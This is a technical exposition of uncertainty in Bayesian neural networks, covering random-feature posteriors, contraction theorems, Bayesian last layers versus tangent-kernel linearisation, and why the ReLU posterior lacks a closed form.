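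A network's output is not linear in its hidden weights, but the same scaling should hold once the data have narrowed the posterior to a small region. A bias-free network with 10 inputs and 10 units has 90 hidden parameters to determine, 9 per unit, because a readout weight can offset the length of each θ_j. If the data determined all 90, each doubling of n would multiply the number of draws needed by 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5·10¹³. Networks with redundant units have fewer parameters to determine, so this factor is a pessimistic estimate for them.

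The dimension is just as damaging as the sample size. In the linear model with d independent coordinates, each with a prior variance 1.3 times its noise variance, the average of D is 2.3^d, which is about 4,000 for d = 10 and about 10³⁶ for d = 100.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that if J is well below the threshold, the estimate typically assigns probability 1 to the region of low marginal likelihood, although the true posterior gives that region almost no probability. The effective sample size does not reliably detect this failure, because it depends only on the draws made. If they all miss the region of high marginal likelihood and have similar marginal likelihoods, the mixture weights are nearly equal and the effective sample size is high.

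If one draw dominates, the between-draw variance vanishes and the prediction is a single Gaussian conditional on one Θ. The uncertainty then looks smaller, although we have learned only which of 200,000 guesses at Θ fit the data best. The predictive variance in the experiments did fall as n grew, mostly near n = p. Fisher and Marzouk suspect that the finite list caused this, and they found that the variance could change with J. The pattern of significant draws was similar for J = 20, 2,000 and 200,000, but this does not show that 200,000 is enough, since all three lists may miss the same region.

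One remedy is to draw the hidden weights from a better distribution than the prior. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) draws from Gaussians fitted around the peaks of the posterior. On a small Bayesian network with 1,000 draws, the effective sample size approached 1,000 as the number of data points n grew, and the gap shrank as 1/n. More data improved the estimate because the posterior came to resemble the fitted Gaussians. The peaks must be found first, which is hard in a large network. Markov chain sampling of the hidden weights avoids using a fixed list of draws.

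### Candidates built to have a high marginal likelihood

Fisher and Marzouk took another route and constructed good candidates directly. They began by asking which feature matrix Φ maximises the marginal likelihood if Φ can be anything. With K the prior covariance of the outputs at the training inputs, the answer is

K = yyᵀ (1 − γ²/yᵀy)

This covariance has rank one, in the direction of y, so it is equivalent to a single feature proportional to the training outputs. In the earlier example, where features were chosen by looking at y, the same kind of feature made pure noise look like a confident pattern.

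ReLU units cannot produce this K, because ReLU values are never negative and so neither are the entries of K. Fisher and Marzouk conjecture that the best achievable K is roughly this one with its negative entries replaced by zero. Only outputs of the same sign are then correlated, so K is a sum of two parts, one built from the positive outputs and one from the negative outputs. Some hidden units respond only at the points with positive outputs, and others only at the points with negative outputs. If n is at most d, hidden weights that achieve this are guaranteed to exist.

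There are many such Θ, and not only because units can be reordered or rescaled. They combined three sources of freedom, with 10 samples of each, to get 1,000 candidates:

- rotations of the feature matrix that keep all its entries nonnegative
- different negative inputs to the units that are off, since a ReLU returns zero for all of them
- samples from the column space of the training inputs, which exploit the fact that fewer than d points do not determine the hidden weights

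All 1,000 candidates have the same training error and marginal likelihood, so each has mixture weight 0.001. But they make different predictions at new inputs. For n = 70, p = 170 and d = 100, the posterior predictive had separate peaks, and the rotations and column-space samples produced more distinct peaks than the choice of negative inputs. Separate peaks also appeared at n = p, where the random draws had usually given a single peak.

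Comparing the constructed hidden weights with the random draws gives direct evidence of degeneracy. Whenever n was at most d, the constructed weights had a marginal likelihood at least as high as the best of the 200,000 draws, and the gap was particularly large for large d with n = p. The single draw that dominated the average in those cases was therefore far from the best hidden weights available. For n above d, the construction did considerably worse than the random draws, so the experiment provides little evidence about that case.

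A weakness of the construction is that the candidates are chosen after seeing the outputs y, so they do not define a prior, and the mixture over them is not the posterior of any model specified in advance. The construction shows that very different predictions can fit the data equally well, but it does not measure how much posterior probability a Gaussian prior would give these candidates, which depends on the volume of weight space around each one. Fisher and Marzouk compared the individual weights with Gaussian draws and found similar distributions, slightly wider for the constructed weights. They note that the comparison ignores correlations between the weights, which are what distinguish the candidates from Gaussian draws.

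### Would a continuous prior fill the gaps?

Separate peaks in the prediction could also come from using a finite list of hidden weights. Fisher and Marzouk note that a continuous prior might add components between the existing ones until the distribution has a single peak.

The mixture over Θ always has some components in the gap between two candidates' predictive means. The predictive mean μ(Θ) is continuous in Θ, so it takes every value in between along any path from one candidate to the other, and a Gaussian prior gives positive density to every Θ. How much these components fill the gap depends on their marginal likelihood and the volume they occupy. If the path crosses hidden weights that fit the training data badly, the gap stays nearly empty.

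Filling the gaps changes the shape of the prediction more than its width. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart has two peaks only if Δ exceeds 2σ, and its variance is σ² + Δ²/4. If draws instead fill the interval between the means evenly, the prediction has one broad hump with variance σ² + Δ²/12. A prediction from either end alone would have variance σ², which is too small in both cases. Fisher and Marzouk also note, without these numbers, that an approximation based on one good Θ would underestimate the uncertainty whether or not the gaps fill.

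The most extensive evidence on continuous priors comes from Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They sampled the posteriors of networks with Gaussian priors on all weights, collecting up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains. In small networks, the chains stayed in separate regions. In networks with many more units than the task needed, the distributions of individual weights and pairs of weights looked smooth, without gaps, and close to the prior. The averaged prediction stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, which they take as a sign that the posterior is one connected surface.

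Part of their explanation is a local calculation. The likelihood is flat in directions of weight space that leave the network's training outputs unchanged, so the posterior variance in those directions equals the prior variance. Redundant units create many such directions.

These results favour filling in only for weights. A projection of thousands of weights onto two of them can look smooth even if the full distribution has separate pieces, and pooling thousands of chains smooths it further. Kobialka and colleagues point out that their theoretical analysis is local and does not determine the full shape of the posterior. They also found that the sampler recovered a wider variety of functions as width increased. So a wide network may well have no gaps and still be very uncertain. That would agree with the candidates Fisher and Marzouk constructed, except that theirs have separate peaks.

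### Does the uncertainty shrink with more data?

The more consequential claim is that the predictive variance does not contract as n, d and p grow together. Fisher and Marzouk increased all three at fixed ratios, with n = 0.7d, and recomputed the mixture over the constructed candidates. At a fixed ratio of p to n, the variance increased with size. They conclude that the prior's influence probably cannot vanish in overparametrised Bayesian networks, and so these networks cannot make confident predictions.

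The result partly follows from the design. All candidates have equal marginal likelihood by construction, so the data never favour one over another, however large n is. The variance could shrink only if the candidates' predictions converged.

With n = 0.7d they should not converge, for a reason that also applies to a continuous Gaussian prior. The likelihood depends on θ_j only through its products with the n training inputs, so the part of θ_j orthogonal to all of them keeps its prior distribution exactly. On average, a fraction 1 − n/d of a random new input's squared length lies outside the span of the training inputs, which is 30% here at any size. Each unit's weighted sum at that input therefore contains a random part that the training data do not constrain. This part adds variance to f(x) in proportion to the sum of the squared readout weights. Under a prior variance of 1/p that sum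 is close to 1, and a sum that shrinks towards zero as the network grows would be far too improbable under the prior.

Predictions also fail to contract in this regime when the hidden weights are fixed. In the limiting formulas for fixed random features, both the predictive variance and the actual error stay above zero, so a prediction that contracted would be overconfident.

### Theorems that prove contraction

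Several recent theorems appear to say the opposite. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, study two-layer ReLU networks with biases under a continuous prior on both sets of weights. The true function has Hölder smoothness β between 0 and 1, meaning that |f(x) − f(x')| is at most a constant times |x − x'|^β. Even the number of units p is random, for example with probability 2^(−p), and the prior is the same for every n and β. They prove that the posterior concentrates on functions whose squared error is of order

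(log n / n)^(2β/(2β + d))

This is the best possible rate for such functions up to the logarithm. Earlier theorems of this kind used priors that changed with the sample size, and "sieve-free" means that the prior no longer depends on it.

The proof rests on how much prior probability lies near the true function:

1. A network with p units can approximate the function to within about p^(−β/d), so accuracy ε takes p ≈ ε^(−d/β) units.
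2. Any network whose weights all lie within a small distance δ of the approximating ones is nearly as accurate. There are p(d + 2) weights and biases, and landing that close has a probability of about δ for each, so the logarithm of the total probability is of order −p log(1/ε).
3. The posterior concentrates at accuracy ε once nε², the evidence in the data against functions that far away, matches this cost. Solving ε^(−d/β) log n = nε² gives the rate.

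The theorem applies to a fractional posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power η below 1. With Gaussian noise of known variance, this is the same as the ordinary posterior with the noise variance multiplied by 1/η, so η = 0.9 overstates the variance by 11%. To bound the squared error, the proof also clips each sampled function at a limit computed from the data. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the ordinary posterior or without clipping.

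The theorem holds d fixed while n grows, and its rate slows sharply as d increases. For β = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data when d = 1, 64 times as much when d = 10, and about 2·10¹⁵ times as much when d = 100. If d grows in proportion to n, the expression does not shrink. It is 0.94 for n = d = 100 and 0.99 for n = d = 1,000. The theorem and the experiment therefore do not contradict each other.

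The readout prior differs as well. For Gaussian priors, Nguyen and colleagues let the readout variance grow with the number of units as p^(3/d), so that the prior gives enough probability to the large readout weights that some approximating networks need. A variance of 1 violates their condition, and Fisher and Marzouk's variance of 1/p is even further from meeting it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem does not show what happens with 1/p, even at fixed d.

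Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, show how much the readout prior alone can matter. Their networks have one input and fixed hidden weights, with the bends evenly spaced, and up to about n units. If the readout prior has sufficiently heavy tails, which get heavier as n grows, the fractional posterior contracts at nearly the best possible rate for smoothness up to 2. In simulations with about √n units, they compared priors with densities proportional to exp(−|w|^a/a) after rescaling, where a = 2 is Gaussian and smaller a means heavier tails. The root-mean-square errors of the posterior mean, averaged over 100 data sets, include these:

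| Readout prior | n = 400 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, scale set using the true smoothness | 0.290 | 0.211 |
| Gaussian, scale set without it | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| Tail exponent a = 1/4, scale set without it | 0.068 | 0.050 |

In the middle row, ten times as much data did not help. The rule for the scale reduces the prior standard deviation of each readout weight roughly tenfold over this range, and a Gaussian that narrow gives almost no probability to the weights the function requires. A heavy-tailed prior with the same scale allows a few large weights. The exact Gaussian formula is correct for the middle row too, but it starts from a poor prior.

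Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that the ordinary posterior also contracts for deep ReLU networks with priors that set most weights to zero or shrink them close to it. In the version with exact zeros, the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than n, whereas the networks of Fisher and Marzouk have p(d + 1) active weights, far more than the number of data points.

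| | Input dimension | True function | Hidden weights | Readout prior | Posterior | Variance or error shrinks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and Marzouk | grows with n | none specified | 1,000 candidates built from the data | Gaussian, variance 1/p | ordinary | no |
| Nguyen and colleagues | fixed | Hölder, β up to 1 | random, continuous | uniform, Gaussian or heavy-tailed, with wide enough spread | fractional | yes |
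| Agapiou and colleagues | fixed | Hölder, β up to 2 | fixed | heavy-tailed | fractional | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | fixed | Besov (allows jumps) | random, mostly zero or near zero | same as hidden weights | ordinary | yes |

Contraction does not guarantee that error bars cover the true value either. Nguyen and colleagues ran simulations with one input and the target |sin(2πx)|^β, which has a sharp notch at x = 1/2. The mean squared error fell steadily as the number of points grew from 64 to 4,096, reaching 0.004 for β = 1 and 0.006 for β = 1/2. But in the example fits they display, at 1,024 and 4,096 points, every 95% interval at the notch missed the true value.

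## Using the formula on trained features

Random draws are a poor way to find good hidden weights, so most people train the network instead. The Bayesian last layer applies the readout formula to the result:

1. Train the whole network by gradient descent.
2. Freeze every weight below the readout, and take the outputs of the last hidden layer at the training inputs as the rows of Φ.
3. Compute the predictive variance from the fixed-feature formula with this Φ.

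The network can have any number of layers, and p is the width of the last hidden layer. Recent work usually keeps the trained network's own output as the mean. This output equals the formula's mean if training has minimised the ridge objective with penalty γ²/s². The extra computation is small because the precision matrix A has only p rows, however many weights lie below the readout.

### The features have already seen the outputs

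The formula assumes that the features don't depend on y, and training breaks this assumption. The training residuals then no longer reflect the noise. If the network nearly reproduces its training outputs, the marginal-likelihood estimate of γ² is close to zero, and so are the error bars. Using held-out data avoids this particular problem.

The formula also counts too few fitted weights, because it includes only the readout weights. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100 readout weights, but training fits all 10,100 weights. With n = 20,000, the bound γ²p/n on the average readout variance at the training points is 0.005γ² for p = 100. The same bound for a linear model with p = 10,100 weights is 0.505γ².

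One can also train the hidden weights to maximise the marginal likelihood, which might seem safer because it penalises flexibility. But it only registers flexibility at the training inputs. Suppose the training points are (1, 1), (2, 2), (5, 5) and (6, 6), with s² = 1 and γ² = 0.25. Unit 1 is max(0, x), and unit 2 is max(0, x − c) with an adjustable bend c. Placing the bend in the gap between the two clusters or moving it past the last point gives:

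| | c = 3.5 | c = 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −4.923 | −4.191 |
| Readout variance at x = 2 | 0.119 | 0.015 |
| Readout variance at x = 3.5 | 0.365 | 0.046 |
| Readout variance at x = 5 | 0.103 | 0.094 |

With the bend in the gap, the variance is about three times as high in the middle as at the ends, which is sensible because there are no data there to determine whether the function bends. But the four points lie on a straight line, so the bend does not improve the fit. The marginal likelihood rises steadily as c moves right from 3.5, until unit 2 is off at every training point and the bulge in the variance is gone.

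The data do not justify that much confidence. The difference in log marginal likelihood makes c = 3.5 about half as probable as c = 6 if both had equal prior probability. Averaging over the two gives a variance of about 0.15 at x = 3.5, three times the value left after picking the winner. Watson and colleagues argued in 2021 that last-layer features can overfit in this way and proposed an augmented marginal likelihood to prevent it, as Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) recount in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (This is Joseph Wilson; a different Wilson led the work on Matheron's rule.)

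Training can also destroy information about the distances between inputs. The readout variance depends on x only through φ(x), so two inputs with the same features get the same error bar. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) describes feature collapse, in which a network trained as a classifier maps inputs far from the training data onto the part of feature space that the training data occupy. No method that works only on the last layer can undo this. Some methods instead constrain training so that distances between feature vectors stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs.

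Their experiments show that the features matter a lot. They froze two networks trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and found 32 directions in feature space along which the training images have almost no component. An image with a large component along these directions counts as unfamiliar. The readout variance is likewise largest along directions that the training data barely cover.

The evaluation measured the probability that the method ranks a random house-number photograph as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so guessing gives 0.5. This probability was 0.223 for a network with 82.1% classification accuracy and 0.792 for one with 93.5%. With the weaker network's features, the method usually ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

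### Adding the earlier layers

One can bring the earlier weights into the formula by linearising the network. For small changes around the trained weights θ̂, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + Σ_k (θ_k − θ̂_k) ∂f/∂θ_k

where k runs over all the weights. This is linear in the changes, so the derivatives serve as features and the exact Gaussian formula applies again. The inner product of the derivative vectors at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in an infinitely wide network it stays constant during training.

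For a two-layer ReLU network, the derivative with respect to w_j is the output of unit j. The derivative with respect to θ_j is w_j x if the unit is on and zero if it is off. The kernel is therefore

φ(x)·φ(x') + x·x' Σ_j w_j², summing over the units that are on at both inputs

The last layer contributes φ(x)·φ(x') to the full kernel, and the hidden weights contribute the rest. The full kernel gives a prior variance at least as large as the last layer's at every input, but using it takes a lot of computation. The feature form now needs a matrix with one row per weight in the network, and the kernel form still needs one with a row per data point.

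Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that standard last layers understate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. Their remedy approximates the missing features by linear combinations of the last-layer features. Let g(x) be the vector of derivatives with respect to all the earlier weights. They choose the matrix C that minimises

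Σ_i ‖g(x_i) − Cφ(x_i)‖²

over the training inputs, and then replace g(x) by Cφ(x). The kernel becomes φ(x)ᵀ(I + CᵀC)φ(x'), which needs only a p-by-p matrix. The readout variance is

φ(x)ᵀ ( ΦᵀΦ/γ² + (I + CᵀC)⁻¹/s² )⁻¹ φ(x)

The method is thus an ordinary Bayesian last layer with prior covariance s²(I + CᵀC) instead of s²I. Its variance is never lower than that of a standard last layer with the same features, γ² and s². Since CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, I + CᵀC is at least as large as I in every direction, and its inverse is at most as large. The posterior precision is therefore no higher than the standard layer's, and the variance is no lower.

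In the two-unit example with training points (1, 1) and (2, 2), the approximation is exact. With one input and no biases, the derivative w_j x of an active unit is w_j/θ_j times the unit's output. The first unit's readout weight of 0.952 therefore multiplies that weight's prior variance by 1.907. The readout variance at x = 3 rises only from 0.429 to 0.439, because the two data points already determine the weight well. The variance at x = −3 doesn't change, because the second unit's readout weight is zero and so its hidden weight has no first-order effect on the output.

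A wider prior does not prevent variance starvation. It also cannot undo feature collapse, because the variance still depends on x only through φ(x). The full tangent kernel could in principle undo it, because x itself appears in that kernel.

The error from replacing g(x) with Cφ(x) depends on how much of g lies outside the span of the last-layer features. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the resulting error in the variance in terms of this residual at the training and test inputs, and the bound scales as 1/γ². They support the approximation by showing that a few eigenvalues account for most of the tangent kernel in their networks, but they acknowledge that this does not prove that the last-layer features span the corresponding directions.

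They also estimate C and ΦᵀΦ by summing over a random subset of k training points and scaling up the result to approximate the sum over all n. Their bound on the error this adds shrinks as 1/√k and does not grow with n.

### What the projected features gained

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the method on five small UCI regression data sets with 20 random seeds, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The standard and projected versions use the same trained network for the mean, so their predictions differ only in variance. The scores are the average negative log density of the held-out outputs, so lower is better. The last column is for a variational last layer, a method that trains the network jointly with a Gaussian distribution over the readout weights.

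| Data set | Standard last layer | Projected features | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The projected features beat the standard last layer on all five datasets in the table, but the Boston result looks fragile. In a separate test on subsets of 30% to 90% of the data, the Boston score was between 2.79 and 2.83, no better than the standard method. The other four scores stayed close to those in the table.

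The largest gains came in a decision problem. At each step, an agent sees a random point in a disc and chooses one of five actions, one of which gives a high reward only when the point is in a small region. The agent chooses by Thompson sampling, so it explores too little if the variance is too small. The projected features reduced the regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) from 1.20 to 0.48 in the easiest version and from 55.8 to 21.8 in the hardest.

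The variational last layer had regrets of 0.46 and 24.4 in the same two versions. It puts no distribution on the earlier weights either, so most of the improvement is possible without modelling uncertainty in the earlier layers. Widening the last layer's distribution in another way works about as well.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 images. Calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.029, and the probability of ranking an unfamiliar house-number image as more uncertain than a familiar image rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

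### Comparing marginal likelihoods at random initialisation

Wilson and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the last layer is sufficient. They compare the marginal likelihoods of the last-layer kernel and the full tangent kernel, extending an earlier analysis by Hodgkinson and colleagues, an overlapping group. Their networks have random weights, and the number of data points, the input dimension and the layer widths grow together at fixed ratios. The outputs are Gaussian noise with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. The theory requires a smooth activation function with mean zero, which excludes the ReLU.

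At the extremes, the limiting negative log marginal likelihood per data point has the form

½ (1/u + ln u + ln 2π)

where u is the total output variance that the model effectively assumes. For one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, in the notation used here:

| Kernel | Layers much wider than n | n much larger than the widths |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | u = γ² + s² | u = γ² |
| All weights | u = γ² + (1 + a)s² | u = γ² + rs² |

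Here a is the mean squared slope of the activation function under a standard Gaussian input, and r is the variance of that slope. The expression is smallest at u = 1, the true variance, where it equals 1.419. In wide networks, both kernels reach this minimum if s² has the right value. When n is much larger than the widths, the full kernel can still reach it, but the last-layer kernel cannot for any assumed noise variance γ² below 1. Its p readout weights are too few to account for the variance of n noisy outputs, so that variance has to come from γ² alone. With γ² = 0.01, the last-layer kernel's value is 48.6 per data point.

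The full kernel avoids this problem because it has so many features. If n, d and p grow in proportion, the number of hidden weights, pd, grows as n², so the full model always has more features than data points, even when n is hundreds of times the width. The extra features correct a noise variance that was set too low, as the columns of random numbers did for Hodgkinson and colleagues.

That makes the last layer's disadvantage less serious than it looks from the figure of 48.6. Its value is 1.57 at γ² = 0.5 and reaches the minimum at γ² = 1, the true noise variance in this setting. Because the outputs are unpredictable, the comparison does not measure how well either kernel represents uncertainty about a function.

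The large-n case matters in practice because the last layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 units, while the ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images. Wilson and colleagues therefore checked whether the gap persists after training. They trained networks on noise, a synthetic target, the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and UCI data, then recomputed the marginal likelihood with the trained network's output as the prior mean. The last layer had the better marginal likelihood in each case.

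This reversal is weak evidence for the last layer because it uses the training outputs twice. The marginal likelihood scores the residuals y − f(x), which training has driven towards zero. With zero residuals, only the determinant term remains, and it gives a better score to the kernel with the smaller covariance. The full kernel is the last-layer kernel plus a positive part, so its determinant is never smaller at equal s², which most of the comparisons used. The last layer therefore scores at least as well whether or not its error bars are correct, and a kernel with no variance would score better than both. Wilson and colleagues find that the determinant term hardly changes in training and that the reversal comes from the data-fit term vanishing.

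### Comparing held-out predictions

Their experiments on held-out data are more informative. To sample from either linearised model, they add Gaussian noise of variance s² to the trained weights and fit the linearised model to the training targets by gradient descent. The weights keep their random starting values along directions that the data do not determine. The spread of the fitted models is the exact posterior spread in the limit as γ² goes to zero.

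If the last layer has fewer units than data points and its features have full rank, the data determine all its weights, so its variance would be zero if the fit ran to completion. The method works because trained features are nearly rank-deficient, and gradient descent makes almost no progress along the weakest directions before it stops. The last layer's variance therefore depends partly on when the fit ends.

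On nine UCI data sets, the variance scale was tuned separately for each model using a validation set. The last layer had a lower negative log density than the full model on seven data sets and a higher one on two. The reported ranges overlap on every data set except the song data, where the last layer was clearly better.

They also compared the models on eight pairings of an image data set, such as ImageNet, with a classifier. On average, the last-layer model used 58% less time and 57% less memory than the full model, and each quality score differed by less than 2%. They used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on film reviews. The probability of ranking a wrong prediction as more uncertain than a correct one was 0.842 for the full model and 0.823 for the last-layer model, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.025. The full model took 2.55 hours and the last-layer model took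 0.26 hours.

A small but fairly consistent difference is not visible in the averages. With disagreement between samples as the score, the full model was better at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones in seven of the eight cases, by 0.1% to 5.5%. The exception was ImageNet. Neither model was clearly better at detecting the classifier's own errors on familiar images. If earlier layers do add useful uncertainty, one would expect to see it on unfamiliar inputs.

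### Whether the two papers measure the same thing

The results of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues and of Wilson and colleagues are compatible, because the last layer can understate uncertainty at a given prior variance s² and still do as well as the full model after tuning. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove a statement about variance at equal noise and prior variances. For their regression experiments, they describe tuning the noise variance but not s². Wilson and colleagues tune the scale for each model separately, which removes any shortfall that a larger s² could fix.

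Wilson and colleagues' settings support this reading. In their one-dimensional regression example, they scaled the last layer's prior variance by hand to ten times that of the full model. In two toy classification problems, the ratios were about five and seven. With these scales, the two models' results looked similar.

Four data sets appear in both papers. The table shows how much the average log density of held-out outputs improved when the method went beyond the standard last layer. This improvement does not depend on the units of the outputs.

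| Data set | Projected features, prior scale not tuned | All weights, scale tuned for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | +0.29 | −0.245 |
| Energy | +0.17 | −0.160 |
| Power | +0.04 | −0.017 |
| Wine | +0.03 | +0.025 |

Wilson and colleagues also used a different architecture, tanh networks with last layers at least twice as wide, so tuning may not explain the whole contrast. A direct test would use the same trained networks to compare projected features with a standard last layer whose s² was tuned on validation data. Neither paper includes this test. Until someone runs it, tuning s² is easier to try, although a single scale, unlike I + CᵀC, cannot widen the prior more in some directions than in others.

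Wilson and colleagues go further and suggest that epistemic uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features rather than in the features themselves. Their comparison cannot establish this, because both models allow only small changes around one trained network. In the example with the gap, training moved the bend of unit 2 beyond all the data. The derivatives with respect to that unit's weights are zero throughout the gap, so the full tangent kernel would not restore the lost variance either. A second network, trained from a different starting point, might have a bend in the gap.

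Ensembles of separately trained networks do include such alternatives. They performed best overall in Wilson and colleagues' image experiments, and Gillis and Trappenberg conclude in their survey that training several complete networks gives the strongest uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble took almost 48 hours, while the last-layer method took 34 seconds on an already trained network.

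## Why the full posterior has no usable closed form

The last-layer and linearised formulas describe uncertainty close to one trained network. The full posterior covers every setting of the hidden weights, including those with a bend in a gap where training left none. Part of the calculation stays exact, because for any Θ we can integrate out the readout weights and get the marginal likelihood L(Θ). Bayes' rule then gives

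p(Θ | data) = p(Θ) L(Θ) / ∫ p(Θ') L(Θ') dΘ'

The readout posterior is Gaussian because its logarithm is quadratic in w. The logarithm of L(Θ) contains the inverse and the determinant of K + γ²I, and the hidden weights enter K through products of ReLU outputs. This makes it non-quadratic in Θ, so completing the square fails.

### One unit and one data point

The smallest possible network already has this problem. Take f(x) = w·max(0, θx), with standard normal priors on w and θ, one observation y = 2 at x = 1, and γ² = 0.25. The single feature at x = 1 is max(0, θ), so

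L(θ) = N(2; 0, 0.25 + max(0, θ)²)

where N(2; 0, v) is the density at 2 of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. For every θ ≤ 0 the unit is off, and the observation can only be noise, four standard deviations from zero. Multiplying L(θ) by the prior density and dividing by the total, which numerical integration puts at 0.0226, gives the posterior.

| θ | L(θ) | Posterior density |
|---|---|---|
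| −1 | 0.00027 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.00027 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.021 |

The posterior over θ has a lopsided hump that peaks near θ = 1.15, plus half of a Gaussian on the negative side with a total probability of 0.6%. The predictive distribution at x = −1 is even less Gaussian. With probability 99.4%, θ is positive, so the unit is off at x = −1 and f(−1) is exactly zero. If θ is negative, f(−1) keeps its prior distribution.

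A computer can evaluate a one-dimensional integral like this in a fraction of a second, so the lack of a formula is not a problem here. "Closed form" is also a loose term. Zeng and Van den Broeck (2023), in *Collapsed Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, consider a network max(0, wx) whose single weight has a uniform posterior between −3 and 3, with noise variance 1, and conclude that the prediction at x = 1 has no closed form. The mean of that prediction is 0.75, since the network outputs zero over half of the weight's range and averages 1.5 over the rest. Their approximate method gives 0.752. The density of the prediction is ½N(y; 0, 1) + [G(y) − G(y − 3)]/6, where G is the cumulative Gaussian from the probit model. G has no elementary formula, but standard statistics packages compute it. Larger networks require many-dimensional versions of G, which are harder to compute.

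### Fixing the readout weights instead

We could try the integrals in the other order, with w fixed and Θ unknown. Record in z_ij whether unit j is on (1) or off (0) at training point i. The full table of these values is the activation pattern, and for a given pattern the output is

f(x_i) = Σ_j w_j z_ij θ_j·x_i

This is linear in the hidden weights. Stack them into one vector of length pd, and stack the vectors w_j z_ij x_i into a vector u_i of the same length. With standard normal priors on the hidden weights, the regression formula applies again and gives a Gaussian with

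precision B = I + Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ/γ² and mean B⁻¹ Σ_i u_i y_i/γ²

The Gaussian posterior for a given activation pattern holds only where the hidden weights produce that pattern. Unit j is on at x_i when θ_j·x_i > 0 and off otherwise, so each pattern imposes np linear inequalities that truncate its Gaussian. Given w, the posterior of Θ is therefore a mixture of truncated Gaussians, one for each pattern. Each component's weight is proportional to the marginal likelihood of its linear model times the probability that its Gaussian satisfies the inequalities.

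The posterior in the one-unit example has two pieces, which meet at θ = 0. With w = 2, the piece for θ > 0 is a Gaussian with mean 0.941 and variance 1/17, truncated at zero. The truncation removes almost none of the Gaussian, and θ ≤ 0 has a probability of only 0.1%. With w = −2, the Gaussian's mean is −0.941, so the truncation leaves only 0.005% of it, and θ ≤ 0 has a probability of 95.5%. The log posterior also has a kink at θ = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 16 when w = 2. *Numerical Generalized Randomized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for piecewise smooth target densities* (2025) uses these posteriors as a test case for samplers because the density is continuous but its gradient is not.

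Removing the condition on the readout weights w requires integrating over them. They appear in B and in the mean, so the probability that the inequalities hold also depends on w. That probability is itself a many-dimensional integral, and there is no standard formula for integrating it over w.

### Counting the pieces

In the space of one unit's hidden weights, each training point x_i defines a boundary θ·x_i = 0, a hyperplane through the origin. The unit's possible activation patterns are the regions between these boundaries. In two dimensions, n lines through the origin cut the plane into 2n sectors. In d dimensions, a new hyperplane adds as many regions as the old ones cut out on its surface, which is a problem of the same kind in d − 1 dimensions. For points in general position, the recursion gives

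2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, k)

patterns per unit, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) traces the count to Cover's work of 1965 and notes that the rank of the data matrix can replace d. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) illustrates it with three points in two dimensions, which give six patterns.

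With ten points in two dimensions, each unit has 20 possible on-off patterns. Five units have 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations of patterns, and each combination requires a Gaussian probability in ten dimensions. Predicting at a new input adds one boundary per unit, which raises the number of combinations to about 5.2 million. With 100 points in ten dimensions, a single unit has about 3.8 trillion patterns. If the number of points n is at most the dimension d, all 2ⁿ on-off patterns can occur.

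Zeng and Van den Broeck also write the prediction as a sum over on-off patterns, but they treat the posterior as given and count only the patterns at the new input. Five units have at most 32 such patterns, and the number doubles with each added unit. The posterior involves more patterns because it depends on whether each unit is on or off at every training point.

A large number of pieces does not prove that the problem is hard, because some method might sum the integrals over them without listing the pieces. If p and d are fixed, the number of pieces grows only as a power of n. For a network with two or three units, one could list the pieces and integrate over each numerically.

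### Which difficulties are theorems

Some of the claims that the posterior is "intractable" rest on complexity theory. Others only describe what people have found hard.

The theorem relevant to a single piece is that computing the exact volume of a region defined by linear inequalities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Zeng and Van den Broeck cite this result as the reason not to integrate over all the weights of a large network. The theorem covers arbitrary regions whose dimension can grow, so it does not prove that every region in a ReLU posterior is hard. Integrating a Gaussian over such a region is no easier in practice, and *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the multivariate cumulative Gaussian.

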